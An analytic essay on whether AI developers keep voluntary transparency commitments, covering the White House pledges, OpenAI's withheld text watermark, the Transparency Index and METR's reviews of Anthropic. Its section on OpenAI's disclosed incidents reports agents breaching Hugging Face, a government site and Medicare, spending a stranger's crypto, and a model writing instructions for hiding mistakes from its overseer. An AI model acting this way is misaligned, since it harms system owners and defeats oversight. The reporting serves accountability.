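In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, share information about risks, and guard their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also promised to reward outsiders who found flaws, develop ways to mark AI-made audio and images, and report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do. Finally, they agreed to research risks to society and work on problems such as climate change. The White House set no penalties and created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

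At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to a further set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main promise was to publish a safety framework explaining which severe risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. They also promised to be open about how they carried this out, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself when the exception applies, though it is still supposed to share more detail with trusted bodies such as its home government.

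### Scores on the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight commitments, using only what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13 percent.

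The results for single questions are more useful for testing the predictions:

| Promise | Companies that had published evidence of keeping it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses their models aren't suited to | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Test for every kind of risk on the White House's list | 2 |
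| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

The top row fits the prediction that firms disclose what costs them little. Describing a model's abilities also helps sell it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score to market forces. The bottom row fits poorly, because helping the public understand AI doesn't seem expensive for companies of this size.

Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its summary and 22.9 percent in its results. The lower figure must be right. No company got all three points available to it, so the five that scored anything could have earned at most 10 of the 48 possible points, or 21 percent. A low score here is poor evidence that a company was careless or had something to hide, though, because describing its security in detail may help a thief.

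A zero means only that the researchers found no public proof. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish such proof. The study is therefore a better measure of how openly companies account for their promises than of whether they keep them. It also can't show that the promises changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent and the next eight 45 percent, and the researchers suspect that the early group's existing practices fit the commitments better.

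The commitments' wording left room for narrow readings. The July 2023 version covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leaders could have kept releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The September version closed much of that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one. Nobody seems to have shown that a company used the gap.

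The scores can't show how narrowly companies read their promises, because the researchers read vague terms generously. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-made content, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and passed by default. OpenAI got a full score on that commitment while holding back a working text watermark.

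### OpenAI's text watermark

The Wall Street Journal revealed OpenAI's watermark in August 2024. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI had been discussing the project for about two years, and the watermark had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words. In one common design, a secret rule marks about half of the possible next words as favoured at each step, and the model is slightly more likely to choose them. Software with the rule can then count the favoured words. Ordinary writing of 200 words should contain about 100 of them, give or take seven or so, and the odds of it containing 130 by chance are below one in 10,000. OpenAI's method may differ in detail, but The Independent's *OpenAI has built a system that can identify text made by ChatGPT* describes the same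 basic idea, a pattern that people can't see but a companion program can detect. A teacher with that program could check an essay with far more confidence than with an ordinary AI detector, which relies on style.

According to the Journal passage quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI commissioned a survey in April 2023 in which people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users, and nearly 30 percent reportedly said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival didn't.

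These results resemble those on AI labels in news, where readers ask for disclosure and then trust the labelled story less. But the same news reader may want the label and react badly to it, whereas OpenAI's two surveys covered different groups. The public wanted to be able to spot AI text, while some ChatGPT users presumably wanted to pass its text off as their own. OpenAI earns its money from the users, so it had a stronger commercial reason for silence than most publishers ever did. The 30 percent said only that they would use ChatGPT less, and people don't always do what they say in surveys, but a company could hardly ignore the figure.

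Columbia Journalism Review connected OpenAI's delay to the White House commitments, in which companies promised "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated". On its own, that phrase seems to include text, but the detailed promise covers only audio and visual content, so OpenAI didn't break it. This differs slightly from reading a vague term narrowly, because the limit was already in the document, under a summary that sounded much broader.

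After the Journal's report, OpenAI updated a blog post from that May to say it was still considering the watermark while it researched alternatives. It worried that the tool could stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language, a concern Cloud Wars also reported. OpenAI added that anyone could defeat the watermark by running the text through a translation program or another model.

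Both objections have some merit. A watermark that a second chatbot can remove will mostly catch people who don't try to hide their use of AI. It would also flag a student who used ChatGPT to polish her English, without showing how much of the thinking was hers. However, these problems would be much the same whether or not rivals used watermarks, and OpenAI had asked its users specifically about losing business to a rival. Outsiders can't tell which reason mattered most to the company.

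In the two years after the report, OpenAI doesn't seem to have released the text watermark. It did attach provenance data to pictures from its image generator, DALL-E 3, and later extended the system to track edits. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, so the risk of losing users didn't stop every developer, though Google may have had less to fear because it has other businesses. Since December 2, 2026, European law has required machine-readable marks even from systems that were already on the market, so the decision is no longer entirely OpenAI's. The law also reduces the risk of losing users, at least in Europe, because rivals have to mark their text too.

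The watermark only partly supports the prediction about lost customers, since OpenAI withheld a disclosure instead of dropping an existing one. It counts against the prediction about outside detection, because a major newspaper exposed the tool and the internal surveys, and the visible result was a revised blog post.

### Three editions of the Transparency Index

For actual cases of dropped disclosures, the best source is a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) was the first edition, and it set out to measure whether developers become more or less open over time. It asks 100 questions about each company, covering the data and computing power behind a model, the model itself, and how people use it. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, compare the three editions:

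| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers' own search |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from the companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' search for six |

The rise in 2024 happened largely because companies had to fill in a report. On average, each one disclosed new information on about 17 of the 100 questions. Some of the answers were easy to give. Several companies, for example, stated that they hadn't used human labour to create training data.

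The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. The researchers rewrote the questions, adding some on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time. xAI scored only 14, but the new companies don't account for the whole fall, because companies from the previous edition also lost points, including Mistral (down 37), Meta (29), OpenAI (14), Google (6), Anthropic (5) and Amazon (2). Mistral and Anthropic hadn't submitted a report this time, which probably lowered their scores. Meta and OpenAI evidently had, yet both fell further than Anthropic.

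Harder questions may account for much of this, but not all of it, because some companies stopped publishing things they had published before. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model, and in 2025 it didn't. Nobody has suggested that customers left AI21 over these figures. It seems more likely that the company stopped because the figures took effort to produce or because it didn't want to inform competitors. So neither the index nor the watermark gives a clear example of a developer that published something, lost customers and withdrew it.

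The index better supports the prediction about cost. Companies disclose least about their training data, their computing power, and what people do with their models. A developer that lists its data sources may expose itself to lawsuits from copyright owners, and Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion. Companies disclose much more about tests of what their models can do, though outsiders usually can't reproduce those tests.

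The top three companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and they averaged 78. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle group, which averaged 36. Wan and colleagues suggest that the big developers want to avoid a very low rank but gain nothing from a high one. Business customers may insist on knowing where a model's data came from before they sign a contract. If so, disclosure helps IBM make sales, and IBM's score of 95 is consistent with the prediction. That score also shows that a developer can answer nearly every question and stay in business.

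These rankings depend heavily on what the researchers ask, so someone could cite a credible one to call a developer either open or secretive. OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, on which IBM scored 53 percent. In the 2025 index, OpenAI came second to last among the six companies that all three editions covered.

### OpenAI's cases of agent misbehaviour

OpenAI has also published information that embarrasses it. In July 2026 its agents, language models that act on their own by browsing the web and running programs, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early September outsiders reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and used it as a message board, which OpenAI had not disclosed. The company then promised a system for reporting such incidents and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal"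 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, Fortune).

The first six cases appeared on September 17. In one, a model in training left itself notes 27 times saying that it needn't be subservient to users. In another, a model wrote instructions to its future self for hiding mistakes from the person overseeing it, including "Be transparent only if asked."

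A month later the list had grown to 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one of the new cases, an agent got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

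These disclosures are strong evidence against the idea that firms reveal only what does them little harm. But the scheme is voluntary and OpenAI can leave cases out, so outsiders don't know what share of the incidents the 19 represent. The disclosures may also have harmed OpenAI less than it seems, because the public already knew from the Hugging Face and German wiki incidents that its agents misbehaved. A company in that position may gain more from looking candid than it loses from another bad story.

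The order of events supports the prediction about outside detection. OpenAI had said for years that it valued transparency, and it built a reporting system within weeks of outsiders finding something it hadn't disclosed. The new promise seems to have had some effect of its own, because OpenAI reported 13 more cases in the next month without an outsider having to find each one.

Most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June, and the public learned of them months later. Often OpenAI hadn't known either. It discovered the June 26 wallet incident in September, and it learned of three of the four cases it added in October only in August or September. A firm that promises disclosure can't report events its own monitoring misses, just as an honest editor can't label a column that a freelancer secretly wrote with AI. Disclosure may be getting faster, since a case from October 6 was on the list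 by October 16.

A delay in disclosure can matter more to people whose systems an agent has entered than to the public. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI didn't name the government in its hospital-bed case, so that case and the Medicare breach may be the same event.

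### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its claims before and after publishing them, which hardly any publisher of automated news did. It issues reports on the risks its models pose, including the risk that AI will speed up AI research so much that people can't keep it safe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed the sections on that risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

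According to the August report, AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also saw a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

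This is the clearest case of a developer reading a term in its own favour, though a mild one. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close and uncertain that guess was. The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

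METR published that review on November 5. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones, so it didn't concede METR's point about July. The timing suggests that the review had some influence, but a company can also be sued for leaving a known risk out of such a filing.

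METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, is the most detailed outside look at a developer's research so far. For eleven weeks, Anthropic gave METR internal training data, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. Most of the METR team concluded that, on clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast wouldn't have surprised them.

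Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it had cut confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its main conclusions and to point out where they rested on redacted material, but it wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

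According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. McCandlish argued that the redacted material was commercially sensitive and might help competitors speed up their research. A British parliamentary committee asked for more information, and on December 4 Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to hand over the unredacted report. She called the loss of verification "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

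Anthropic's reason may be entirely sincere. If faster AI research is dangerous, so is a list of the methods that speed it up. But the list is valuable to competitors, so a company that cared only about money would redact the same pages, and outsiders can't infer Anthropic's motive from the redactions. The Seoul commitments allow secrecy on both grounds, but the company is expected to share more with trusted bodies instead. A British committee isn't part of Anthropic's home government, and METR, which did see the evidence, is arguably the kind of body the signatories had in mind.

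Companies can give evaluators access without heavy redaction. Earlier in the year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on the danger of agents inside these companies escaping control. METR stated that none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text. Research speed is more commercially sensitive, which probably explains the heavier redaction in the November assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions in that assessment but accepted them if they were necessary to get a report at all. He also suggested that Congress subpoena the company for the redacted material.

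METR's work complicates the prediction about outside detection, because the detection depended on Anthropic's voluntary cooperation. While Breton could read CNET's label without asking anyone, METR could look only at what Anthropic agreed to show it, and the company could decline individual requests.

### How developers differ from publishers

A football fan reading a StatSheet recap in 2010 didn't know that software might have written it, so he could infer nothing from the missing label. But the researchers and business customers who follow AI developers know what a thorough report contains and notice when a section disappears. METR can even mark the exact places where a company removed evidence. The economists' argument that a firm's silence reveals that it has something to hide should therefore apply better to AI developers than it did to publishers, and IBM's score suggests that it sometimes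 does. Still, this pressure hasn't been strong enough to stop the general decline in the index, and ordinary chatbot users are in much the same position as the football fan.

StatSheet advertised its automation to investors while its readers knew little about it, and AI developers also have good reason to publicise what their models can do. But a company that sells shares can get into serious legal trouble for misleading buyers. This gives it a reason, which no small local publisher had, to disclose bad news. The strength of that reason depends on whether investors think a risk will affect the share price.

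The biggest difference between publishers and AI developers is that developers sometimes have a security reason to withhold information. Telling readers that a template produced an earnings report hurts nobody, so publishers had no public-spirited excuse for silence. A developer could do real harm by publishing everything about how it protects its models or about a dangerous ability it had found. Some silence from AI developers is therefore right and shouldn't be counted as concealment. But security is also a convenient excuse, because a company that invokes it can't be expected to prove in public that secrecy is necessary.

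These differences mostly don't apply to the text watermark, which concerned ordinary people reading ordinary text. The company's main known worry was its customers, and security had little to do with it. The publishers' history is therefore probably a better guide to how developers will handle labels on AI-written text than to how they will report dangerous abilities.

### The argument that voluntary labels fall short

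Salomé Viljoen, a law professor at the University of Michigan, explains why even sincere firms may do too little. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she starts from the McClatchy dispute and calls voluntary labelling by companies such as Spotify and The New York Times "laudable", but she worries about how such schemes will fare in a market. Many people want work made by humans, but machines can imitate it very cheaply and customers can rarely tell the difference. A firm that passes off AI work as human therefore saves money and probably won't get caught.

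Customers can't punish a firm for selling them something they didn't want if they don't detect it. A company can therefore earn praise for announcing a labelling policy and then spend too little on enforcing it, which Viljoen calls "humanwashing". The disclosure formula rests on similar reasoning but leaves out the reward a firm gets for announcing a policy, whether or not it carries the policy out.

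She would put a legal duty on the company, because it already knows whether AI made the work and the customer would have to guess. Contract law often treats hidden defects in the same way. Some people ask why it matters if nobody can tell. She replies that the law doesn't require shoppers to justify wanting to know about child labour or genetically modified food, and that if customers care, firms should have to answer honestly. She accepts that the US Constitution limits such duties, particularly for political speech or where nobody is buying anything.

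Viljoen's argument fits the text watermark well, since users can't see whether a watermark is there. It fits the METR reviews less well, because an expert who has seen the internal data can catch a misleading claim. Hardly anyone can do the same for labels on everyday text.

There is also a reasonable case for voluntary schemes. Wang and colleagues note that such schemes let companies try different approaches, pursue goals other than avoiding lawsuits, and follow one set of practices across countries with different laws. They can also start quickly. The White House got its first seven signatures in July 2023, more than a year before the EU AI Act entered into force, and the companies promised to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. Anthropic gave METR access that few legislators would have thought to demand, and a company forced to give such access might have sent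 lawyers to the interviews instead of researchers.

Some of the weaknesses can also be fixed without a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing, listing what it did for each promise and what it changed. Outsiders could then at least tell which promises altered the company's behaviour and which described what it was already doing.
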